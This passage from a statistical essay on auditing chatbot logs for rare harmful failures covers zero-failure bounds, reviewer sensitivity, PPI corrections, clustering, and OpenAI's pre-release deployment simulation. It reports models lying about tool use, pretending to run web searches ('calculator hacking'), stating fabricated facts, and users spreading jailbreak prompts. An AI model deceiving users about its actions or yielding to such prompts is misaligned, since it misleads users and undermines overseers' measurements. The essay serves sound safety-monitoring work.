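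The next table applies mixtures to the invented audit's 100,000 draws. Suppose 0.1% of conversations each score 0.5 and include 700 of the 1,000 failures. Another 1% each score 0.03 and include 200 failures, and the rest each score 0.0002 and include the last 100. The second column counts a failure twice if the auditors draw it twice.

| Share of draws made uniformly | Average number of draws that find a failure | Relative standard error | Bound per 100,000 if none is found |
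|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 357 | 71% | 15.0 |
| 50% | 179 | 43% | 5.0 |
| 75% | 90 | 39% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 37 | 42% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 3.0 |

Of these five plans, the one that makes three quarters of its draws uniformly gives the most precise estimate, and its zero-failure bound is only a quarter higher than that of a fully uniform sample. Drawing entirely by risk finds four times as many failures but gives a less precise estimate and a higher zero-failure bound. Individual selection probabilities add little here. They reduce the best relative standard error the company could reach from 41% with two strata to 39%, because in both designs most of the error comes from the 100 failures with low scores.

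The right mixture depends on the quality of the scores. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) study a method that favors items whose labels an AI model is least certain about. They warn that poor uncertainty estimates can make the method's results noisier than those of uniform sampling, and they choose the mixture to prevent this. In one experiment in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), a rule that used pilot data to mix uniform sampling with sampling by uncertainty gave uniform sampling a median share of 75%. The invented company's pilot would provide so little information that the company would have to choose the share in advance, and a high share of uniform sampling is safer.

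Financial auditors have a similar problem when they use AI scores to choose which transactions to check. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) finds that selecting transactions by value multiplied by score works well if the score is guaranteed to be close to the true error. Without that guarantee, the calculation has to allow for the worst possible mismatch, and the bounds can become very wide. The paper suggests selecting by value alone and then using the scores to reduce the noise in the estimate. If the scores turn out to be unrelated to the errors, the method adjusts to give them little or no weight.

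Pinterest also uses each daily sample to estimate prevalence in separate countries or parts of the site, by recording how many of an item's views came from each. The invented company could do the same for languages, but a clean sample gives a much looser bound on the failure rate in a small group. With three quarters of the draws made uniformly, the bound for the whole service is about 3,750 failures a month. All of those failures could be in a language that accounts for 2% of conversations, so the bound for that language is about 190 failures per 100,000 conversations.

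## Correcting for reviewers that miss failures or raise false alarms

Every bound so far assumes that the reviewers label each sampled conversation correctly. When there are 100,000 conversations to read, a language model usually does most of the labelling, because people are slow and expensive. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model instead of people at Pinterest made labelling about 15 times faster and cut its cost by more than a factor of ten.

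Like a flag, a reviewer has a *sensitivity*, *s*, the share of real failures it catches. It has a *false positive rate*, *f*, the share of harmless conversations it marks as failures. Missed failures can make an upper bound on the failure rate too low, while false alarms make the rate look too high.

### Missed failures

Suppose people check every conversation that the model marks and reject all the false alarms. A sampled conversation then produces a confirmed failure only if it contains a failure, which has probability *p*, and the model marks it, which has probability *s*. If the sample produces no confirmed failures, the rule of three limits the product *sp* to 3/*n*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is

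*p* = 3/(*ns*).

For the invented audit, a sensitivity of 60% raises the bound from 3 to 5 in 100,000.

| Sensitivity | Bound per 100,000 | Bound per month | Clean logs needed for a bound of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 3,330 | 333,000 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 30% | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 30 | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |

Machine labels are cheap, so the company can make up for low sensitivity by labelling more logs, as long as it knows the sensitivity. Dividing the bound by the sensitivity also works for stratified and weighted samples, and for samples with a few confirmed failures. With one confirmed failure and 60% sensitivity, the bound is 4.74/0.6, or 7.9 in 100,000.

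### False alarms

False alarms distort the estimate much more if nobody checks them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model wrongly marks about 100 of the 100,000 sampled conversations as failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the sample contains one real failure on average. A company that counted every marked conversation as a failure would report about 100,000 failures a month when the true number was 1,000.

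Dobi and colleagues analyse this problem for Pinterest. The share of items that the model marks is, on average,

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, the relative error of *m* is close to *f*/*p* − (1 − *s*). Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but *f*/*p* grows without limit as violations become rarer. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false positives. With a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate is about 90% too high. At these error rates, the two errors cancel out only when about 1% of views go to violating content.

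Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while holding sensitivity above a minimum. It publishes the uncorrected figure unless the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The invented audit is far above that threshold, since nearly all of its marks are false. The mistakes may still be understandable, since Pinterest's experts usually find that a false positive is close to what the policy forbids.

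### Two-stage review

In *two-stage review*, a model labels the whole sample and people read only the conversations it flags. The invented company's staff would read about 100 conversations instead of 100,000.

The company should therefore instruct the model to mark conversations more broadly. Pinterest has to avoid false alarms because it publishes the machine labels directly, but auditors who check every mark can tolerate many more of them in exchange for higher sensitivity. Suppose a broader instruction raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 2% and the sensitivity from 60% to 90%. People then have to read about 2,000 conversations, but the bound falls from 5 to 3.3 in 100,000.

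The company could also label every conversation three times and send it to people if any of the three labels is "failure". If each label caught 60% of failures independently, the three together would catch 94%, compared with 65% for a majority vote. Labels from the same model probably miss many of the same failures, so the real gain would be smaller.

Two-stage review misses any failure that the model doesn't mark, because people read only the marked conversations. If reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 unmarked conversations and found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate among all unmarked conversations would still be 3 in 1,000. A human review large enough to give a useful bound would make the model unnecessary.

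Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they reject a tenth of the real failures that the model marks, the combined sensitivity falls from 60% to 54% and the bound rises to 5.6 in 100,000. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, a sample with 100 false alarms has a 63% chance of including at least one that they confirm as a failure. A second opinion would remove some of these errors. But if the company asks for second opinions only on confirmed failures, the second reviewers will also reject some real ones, and the company has to include that loss in the sensitivity.

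### An automatic check that found nothing

Automatic review can fail badly, as Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found in *Catching One in Five*, a study of a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations, the gate marked none as a failure, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Typical problems in the study included phantom items in the customer's basket and orders the chatbot failed to place after the customer had confirmed them.

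The zero does not show that the language model missed these defects, because the company had not connected the gate to the model's scores. The model scored every conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, but the gate failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the model noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate still passed all 220. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the basket or the confirmation step. The model had no suitable category for such problems and scored 113 of them under brand voice.

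The study is also limited to one chatbot for one brand, and its simulated conversations deliberately included many situations that the gate handles badly. A single analyst identified the 23 defects. In a separate check, two people independently labelled 80 conversations and agreed on 72. One marked 15 as defective and the other nine, with eight in common. Zhang and colleagues report that seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one person had missed. If the eight shared ones were also real, the person who marked nine missed at least six of 15 real defects, so that person's sensitivity was at most 60%.

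Zhang and colleagues conclude that a gate that marks nothing cannot bound the true defect rate without separate human data. This is right for their gate, which caught none of the 23 defects. Its sensitivity *s* could therefore be zero, and 3/(*ns*) then has no upper limit. But if separate tests show that a reviewer catches at least 60% of failures, a sample with no marks does support a bound. The auditors need such tests before they can interpret a sample with no marks.

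### Testing sensitivity with planted failures

Auditors can measure sensitivity by mixing known failures into the logs and counting how many the reviewers confirm. The planted cases should go through the whole process, from the model's first label to the final count. A handful would have shown that the ordering company's gate ignored the quality scores.

Suppose the invented company plants 20 failures and the reviewers catch all 20. As in the test of the flag, the auditors allow a 2.5% chance of error for this result and another 2.5% for the log sample, which keeps the total at 5% or less:

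1. A reviewer with sensitivity *s* catches all 20 with probability *s*<sup>20</sup>. Setting this to 0.025 gives a lower limit on *s* of 0.025<sup>1/20</sup>, or 83%.
2. With no confirmed failures in 100,000 logs, the 97.5% upper bound on the rate of *confirmed* failures is 3.69 in 100,000.
3. Dividing 3.69 by 0.83 gives an upper bound on the true failure rate of 4.4 in 100,000, or about 4,400 failures a month.

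The next table repeats the calculation for other test results.

| Planted failures | Caught | Lower limit on sensitivity | Bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 69% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 83% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 18 | 68% | 5.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 96% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% | 7.4 |

The auditors can lower the bound from 4.4 to about 4.1 by splitting the 5% into 4% for the logs and 1% for the planted cases, provided they choose this split beforehand.

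Even a bound of 4.4 in 100,000 is cautious. If that were the true rate and the sensitivity were 83%, a clean sample and a perfect test would each have a probability of 2.5%, so both would happen in about one audit in 1,600. Buehler's method accounts for this joint probability. If the auditors decide in advance to rank a clean sample with all 20 planted failures caught as the most reassuring result, the method gives that result a bound of 3.0 in 100,000, the same as for a perfect reviewer. Every other result needs a separate calculation, so the simpler method is easier to explain in a public report.

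### Whether planted failures resemble real ones

All these figures assume that planted failures are as easy to recognise as real ones, though they don't have to be as rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that error rates measured on one set of cases still apply to another with a different share of failures, as long as the model is equally likely to mark a real failure in both. That condition is plausible for a model that labels each conversation separately. But people may be more alert when they keep finding failures, so auditors who test human reviewers should spread the planted cases thinly and not announce them.

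The type of failure matters more. In the ordering study, automatic review did best on problems visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, and worst on problems recognisable only by comparing several messages. Planted cases, like the red-team examples for testing a flag, are likely to be the easy type.

Suppose 30% of real failures are blunt instructions to stop a medicine, and the other 70% develop over a long conversation. If the reviewers catch 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second, their overall sensitivity is 42.5%, and the correct bound is 7.1 in 100,000. If the auditors plant 20 failures and all are blunt instructions, there is a 36% chance that the reviewers catch every one and the auditors report a bound of 4.4 in 100,000.

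Testing a reviewer on one kind of failure may therefore reveal little about how well it detects another. When Pinterest compared models with a single trained reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6's sensitivity was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's in one policy area and four points lower in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher sensitivity than the reviewer in both areas, but also more false positives.

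Sensitivity can also change when the company replaces the chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a reviewing model's quality by *Youden's J*, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one that marks at random. On biology questions, the same reviewing model had a *J* of 0.53 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.18 when it graded answers from Gemma 3. An analysis that used one set of error rates for both made Gemma 3 look 22 points less accurate than Qwen 2.5, although it was about five points more accurate. The invented company should therefore make its planted cases from the current chatbot's conversations and repeat the test after each new release.

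### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A company may want to avoid checking every mark and correct the total statistically instead. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the formula for the share of marked items, which can also be written as

*m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*.

Solving for *p* gives

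*p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

Subtracting the false positive rate from the share of conversations marked as failures removes the expected false alarms. Dividing the result by Youden's *J*, which is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, makes up for the missed failures. If a model marks 12% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 8.2%.

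This correction works well when failures are common, but in the invented audit the true failure rate is only 1 in 100,000. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the model marks an average of 100 false alarms and 0.6 real failures. The total typically varies by about ten from one sample to the next, far more than the 0.6 real failures. The corrected estimate is about 16,700 failures a month if the model marks 110 conversations, and about *minus* 16,700 if it marks 90. About 46% of such audits would give a negative estimate.

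These figures assume that the auditors know the false positive rate exactly. If they estimate it from 10,000 harmless conversations, they can expect 10 false alarms but may easily see 7 or 13. An error of that size changes the corrected estimate by about 50,000 failures a month. To reduce the typical error from this source to 1,000 failures a month, people would have to label about 28 million harmless conversations. Dobi and colleagues also find that the false positive rate is the main source of uncertainty when violations are rare, and they plan their human checks to include enough harmless items.

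*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a failure rate is below a target. People label a small sample to estimate the model's error rates, and the model labels a much larger one. The service passes if the share of the large sample that the model marks as failures is far enough below the share expected from a service exactly at the target. The required margin allows for chance variation in both samples. One of the paper's main examples has a target of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels.

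With a target of 5 in 100,000, the test would be almost useless for the invented company. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, the service would need 86 marks or fewer to pass. A service that never failed would still average 100 false alarms, so it would pass only about 9% of the time. Two-stage review with the same model can show that the rate is no more than 5 in 100,000, and a service without failures would always pass if people rejected every false alarm.

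### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, also combines many machine labels with a few human ones, but does not estimate sensitivity and the false positive rate separately. People label a small random sample, and a model labels both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is the model's rate in the large sample minus the amount by which the model's rate exceeds the human rate in the small one.

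Suppose a model marks 12% of the large sample and 13% of the small one, and people find failures in 9% of the small one. The model's rate is four points too high in the small sample, so the PPI estimate is 12% minus four points, or 8%. Adding the difference between the model's two rates (12% − 13%, or −1 point) to the human rate of 9% gives the same result. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the difference between the model's rates by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the machine labels are poor, the weight is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

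Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answer to another chatbot's, a question with common outcomes. They used three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons, treated the human labels as known for a random tenth of each set, and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 label the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random tenths. *Coverage*, the share of intervals that contained the true value, should be 90% here.

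| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels without correction | as low as 0% | not comparable |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27–30 |
| PPI | slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |

An interval 76 to 96 points wide is almost useless for a figure that must lie between 0% and 100%. The Rogan–Gladen correction did badly partly because the reviewing models had a *J* of only 0.14 to 0.46, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error. Chen and colleagues also prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the reviewing model is perfect.

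Lee and colleagues got much better results from the Rogan–Gladen correction on other preference data, with GPT-4.1-mini as the reviewing model. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 points wide. They prefer this correction because it remains unbiased when the share of failures differs between the human-labelled set and the logs, while PPI does not. Auditors can therefore use planted failures with the Rogan–Gladen correction, but PPI needs a random sample of real conversations.

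Neither result helps auditors much with rare failures. Chen and colleagues also ran simulations, but only with true rates from 10% to 90%. If the invented company asks people to label 1,000 random conversations for PPI++, the chance that these include even one failure is about 1%. If the machine labeler has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best weight for its labels is about 0.006, because almost every conversation it flags is a false alarm. PPI++ then relies almost entirely on the 1,000 human labels, and if those contain no failures, they give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000.

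*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about *R*<sup>2</sup>, the share of the variation in human labels that the machine labels explain. For the invented audit, *R*<sup>2</sup> is about 0.4%, which would save four labels in 1,000. If people checked every mark and removed the false alarms, *R*<sup>2</sup> would rise to about 60%, even though the model would still miss 40% of failures.

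Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, combine a PPI-style correction with a method that repeatedly chooses which item people should label next. They found that their original formula also sometimes underestimated the error when people could label only a few items, which made the intervals too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. They added a term that widens the intervals, but this term, like the margin in the textbook formula, is zero if the labelled sample has no failures and the model predicted none.

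## Repeated users, missing traffic and changing use

Even if reviewers label every conversation correctly, the bound can be too low for the claim a company wants to make. The rule of three assumes the sampled logs are independent. It also covers only the traffic in the sampling frame during the period the logs come from.

### Several logs from the same user

Suppose the invented service has 20 million users, each with five conversations a month. Instead of drawing 100,000 single conversations, the auditors draw 20,000 users and read all five of each user's conversations. They still read 100,000 conversations, but failures often cluster in a few users. For example, someone looking for a reason to stop taking a medicine may bring it up repeatedly.

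Suppose also that every affected user gets the dangerous advice in three of their five conversations. If the failure rate is 9 in 100,000 conversations, the service has 9,000 failures a month but only 3,000 affected users, or 15 in 100,000 users. A sample of 20,000 users contains three affected users on average, so about 5% of audits find none. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after an audit that finds no failures is therefore 9 in 100,000 conversations instead of 3.

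The *intra-cluster correlation*, written *r*, measures how strongly failures cluster. For a rare failure, it is close to the chance that a second conversation from the same user contains a failure, given that the first one does. In the example, two of the user's other four conversations do, so *r* is 0.5. With *m* logs from each user, the *design effect* is

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

The design effect is the average number of failures from the same user as any given failure, including that failure. Here it is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. Dividing the number of logs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 100,000 logs are equivalent to only about 33,000 independent ones.

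| Correlation *r* | Design effect, 5 logs per user | Bound per 100,000 | Design effect, 50 logs per user | Bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9.0 | 25.5 | 76 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 50 | 150 |

Even a weak correlation between logs from the same user raises the bound a lot if the auditors read many logs from each user. With 50 logs from each of 2,000 users, a correlation of 0.1 makes the bound about six times as high.

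If the auditors know *r*, the design effect gives a cautious bound. For a given *r*, a clean sample is most likely when all affected users have the same number of failures, as in the example. If some have one failure and others have five, the true bound is somewhat lower.

When the sample contains failures, auditors can divide both the number of logs and the number of failures by the design effect. With three failures in 100,000 logs and a design effect of 3, they would treat the result as one failure in about 33,000 logs. The bound is then 14 in 100,000, compared with 7.75 if they ignored the clustering. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) uses adjusted counts of this kind to compare risks between two groups. In simulations, the intervals from its best methods contained the true value about as often as they should.

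The original audit sampled conversations individually, so its bound for that month holds however strongly failures cluster. For the same reason, Williams and colleagues could assume independent draws when they calculated their detectable threshold.

Clustering still affects how well such a bound applies to later months. Suppose that an average of one new account a month runs a script that produces 1,000 failures, and that the number of such accounts varies by chance. About 37% of months have no such account. Auditors could read all 100 million conversations from one of those months without finding a failure, and the next month would still have a 63% chance of at least 1,000.

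### Why a clean sample cannot show the correlation

Auditors estimate the correlation *r* by comparing how often failures occur together in one user's logs with how often they occur overall. If the sample contains no failures, auditors can't make this comparison, and correlations of 0 and 1 both fit the data.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of software agents, ran into this problem. In one part of the study, the event of interest never occurred in 141 trials, but the trials came from only nine configurations of the experiment. Treating the trials as independent gave an upper bound of 2.65%, which earlier drafts had presented as the main gain in precision. Counting each configuration once gave a bound of about 30%. (Both are upper ends of two-sided 95% intervals.)

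The study also shows that at a correlation of 0.1, the 141 trials gave only as much information as about 40 independent ones, and the bound was 8.8%. At 0.5, they gave as much as about ten, and the bound was 27%.

The researchers set a target of at most 20% in advance, but later recognised that their design could not have met it. They had planned for at least ten configurations. By their method, ten clean configurations would give a bound of about 28%, and reaching 20% would have taken 16. Log auditors who read several conversations per user should likewise plan by the number of users rather than the number of conversations.

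Auditors could borrow a value of *r* from an earlier audit or from a more common failure, but some kinds of failure may cluster much more than others. For example, a user who gets a chatbot to write sexual content probably tries again, while a user who gets wrong advice about a medicine may never ask again.

Related logs may also come from different users. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the exact zero-count bound to limit how often a detector of AI-written text raises false alarms on human writing. It warns that the bound may not hold if documents share an author or a "prompt lineage". Usage logs can share a prompt lineage when an app sends the same template for every customer, or when a company gives one instruction to a thousand software agents. The same failure can then appear in all the resulting logs. If auditors sample such groups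 as a whole, they should treat each group as a cluster.

### Sampling or counting users

Auditors can avoid the unknown correlation by reading only one conversation from each user. If every user has five conversations, reading one from each of 100,000 users gives the ordinary bound of 3 in 100,000.

Differences in how much people use a service complicate this remedy. Suppose a few users have 500 conversations a month and the average is still five. If every user is equally likely to be selected, each conversation from a very active user is only a hundredth as likely to be sampled as it would be under uniform sampling. By the formula for unequal selection probabilities, the bound on the share of conversations with a failure rises to 300 in 100,000. Drawing conversations uniformly from the whole frame gives each one the same chance of selection, and in a frame this large it rarely selects the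 same user twice.

The other remedy is to bound the share of users affected. If auditors read every conversation of 20,000 users and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15 affected users in 100,000, or 3,000 people a month. This bound requires no assumption about *r*, because each affected user is counted once, however many failures they had.

It is also often the more useful figure, since a company may care most about how many people receive dangerous advice. But it puts a much looser limit on the number of failures. With five conversations per user, 3,000 affected users could have at most 15,000 failures, the same total as in the table for a correlation of 1. If some users have thousands of conversations, the limit could be far higher.

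### Traffic outside the sampling frame

Suppose now that 20% of the service's conversations are missing from the logs that the auditors can search. The auditors draw 100,000 conversations from the other 80% and find no failures. They would have got the same result if every missing conversation contained a failure. Without further assumptions, the bound for all traffic is therefore

0.8 × 3/100,000 + 0.2 × 1 = 20.0024%,

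or just over 20 million conversations a month. Reading more logs from the frame can only reduce the last 0.0024 percentage points.

Nobody would expect every missing conversation to fail. But to report an upper bound below that worst case, the company has to assume a limit on the failure rate among the missing conversations, and the result depends almost entirely on that assumption.

| Assumed limit on the failure rate in the missing 20% | Bound for all traffic per 100,000 | Bound per month |
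|---|---|---|
| None | 20,002 | 20,002,400 |
| 100 times the bound for the frame | 62 | 62,400 |
| 10 times the bound for the frame | 8.4 | 8,400 |
| The same as the bound for the frame | 3.0 | 3,000 |

Even a small sample from the missing part would help far more than a stronger argument about what that part probably contains. The auditors can treat the missing part as another stratum. If they find no failures in 1,000 random conversations from it, the bound for all traffic falls from 20% to 60 in 100,000, with no assumption about the missing part. If they find none in 25,000, the bound falls to 2.4 in 100,000, the same as for a uniform sample of 125,000 from all traffic with no failures.

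Exclusions like this are normal. Williams and colleagues studied only ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API, which other companies use to build products on the models. They also left out Temporary Chats, which do not stay in a user's history, and, for technical reasons, all conversations with file attachments. They say their failure rates best represent this filtered traffic.

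Each exclusion could remove conversations with an unusual failure rate. People who want to hide what they are doing may prefer a Temporary Chat. Companies that use the API can give the model their own instructions. In an audit of advice about medicines, excluding conversations with attachments could remove many of the most relevant ones, because patients may upload a prescription or a hospital letter.

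The invented company should therefore describe the sampling frame whenever it states the bound, and say how much traffic lies outside it. The sample supports the claim "No more than 3 in 100,000 conversations, excluding business customers and conversations with attachments, which make up 20% of traffic". If the company leaves out the exclusions, readers will apply the figure to conversations that had no chance of being sampled.

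### Use that changes after the audit

A bound describes the month the logs came from. Suppose the service had 100 failures in that month. A few days later, someone posts a prompt online that makes the chatbot drop its caution about medicines. The prompt works half the time, and people use it in 20,000 of the next month's conversations. The service then has about 10,000 failures, more than three times the bound of 3,000, although the model has not changed and the auditors made no mistake.

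If the red team already knows a prompt that works, a clean sample shows only that few people were using it. The old logs put no upper bound on how many people will copy it later. The company can at least notice the change quickly by sampling every week. If the 10,000 failures are spread evenly over the month, each weekly sample of 25,000 conversations has about a 92% chance of containing at least one.

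Companies also look for such prompts themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released that July, describes more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI tries to reproduce it, adds protection against it and tests again. The retest can show that the reported prompt no longer works, but people may still find variants.

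Use can also change without any attack. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, new tools, changes in privacy settings and seasonal habits. When a company replaces the model, it does not yet have logs of the new one to sample.

### Answering old prompts with a new model

With *deployment simulation*, a company can estimate the failure rates of a new model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues tested the method at OpenAI:

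1. They drew user messages uniformly from conversations with an earlier model and kept each conversation up to that message.
2. They removed everything after the message and had the new model write the next answer.
3. An automated search looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, so that the team could add them to the list of known failures.
4. A grading model labelled each new answer according to fixed instructions. The share that it labelled as failures was the forecast.
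5. After the release, the same grading model labelled answers from real traffic, and the team compared the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others involved deceptive behaviour, such as lying about tool use.

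The simulation replaces only one answer per conversation. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments that simulated several turns. But when a failure builds up over forty messages, the old model has written all the earlier answers, so the simulation cannot show whether the new model would have led the user to the same point.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. OpenAI also warns that the study could not be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

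The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results as failures per 100,000 answers. The second column gives the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. Calculator hacking is the pretended web search described earlier, and *fabricated facts* are statements that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise.

| Kind of failure | Previous model | Forecast | Observed | Error of the forecast |
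|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times too low |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 4% too low |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |

A forecast that calculator hacking would stay at its previous rate would have been off by a factor of about three instead of 21. The actual forecast was too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of failure and too high for seven.

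Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a company that wants an upper bound. Suppose the invented company runs a new chatbot on 100,000 old prompts and finds no dangerous advice. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 for the failure rate *in the simulation*. If the simulation understates the real rate as badly as it did for calculator hacking, the real rate could be about 62 in 100,000. Running more prompts would lower the first figure but would not make the simulation more realistic.

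The method was better at predicting the direction of change. When the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the challenging prompts. Across all kinds of failure, it was right for 84% of changes that large.

### The registered comparisons

Williams and colleagues also registered two tests of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance. If a forecast is *p* and the graders find *K* failures in *N* answers, its score is

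−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*))/*N*.

A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising.

The results did not support the prediction that the simulation would do better than assuming no change from the previous model. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). Common failures have a large effect on this average, and the simulation would have had the better average if fabricated facts were left out.

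The other prediction was that the simulation would beat forecasts from challenging prompts. It did so for six of the nine kinds of disallowed content with such forecasts, and on average (*p* = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

The timing weakens the evidence further. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, although nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before the release, gave *p*-values of 0.64 and 0.13 in the two tests.

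The simulation can still be useful despite these results. Assuming that rates will stay the same works well when a new model behaves much like the old one, as GPT-5.4 often did, but this assumption cannot predict a sudden increase. Lying about tools became more than three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because users send different prompts to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on prompts from both its own deployment and GPT-5.2's.

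- Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated answers to its own users' prompts with its real answers isolates the error from the simulation.
- Comparing its simulated answers to the two sets of prompts isolates the effect of changed prompts.

The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If it had reproduced the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated answers and the software that generated the real ones, and has since fixed that difference. The simulation error and the remaining error can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that both were small.

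This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software but cannot stop users from changing their habits. However, the study covers successive chat models whose users mostly kept doing similar things. Williams and colleagues warn that it does not show how well the method would work after a large jump in a model's capabilities.

The age of the prompts also matters. The typical change in failure rates was larger within one model's deployment than between models, although the largest changes occurred between models. The team had drawn prompts from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better.

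OpenAI has continued to use the method. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cautions that its estimates "reflect a particular point in time" and sometimes have significant biases. By July, the simulation had improved, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own prompts. But the software had changed so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April. To test its forecasts, a company has to keep the old measurement procedure running until the results are in.

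For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with one of the old, so that errors common to both would tend to cancel. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. This method can help decide whether a new model is worse, but it does not by itself bound the real rate.

### Simulating agents

Software agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on what their tools return. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model generate the tools' responses. To make them realistic, they gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

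They tested the method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick out the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without the extra information and in 49.5% with all of it, which is about what guessing would produce.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, so they are a narrow sampling frame for a product with outside customers. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

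### A public substitute for private logs

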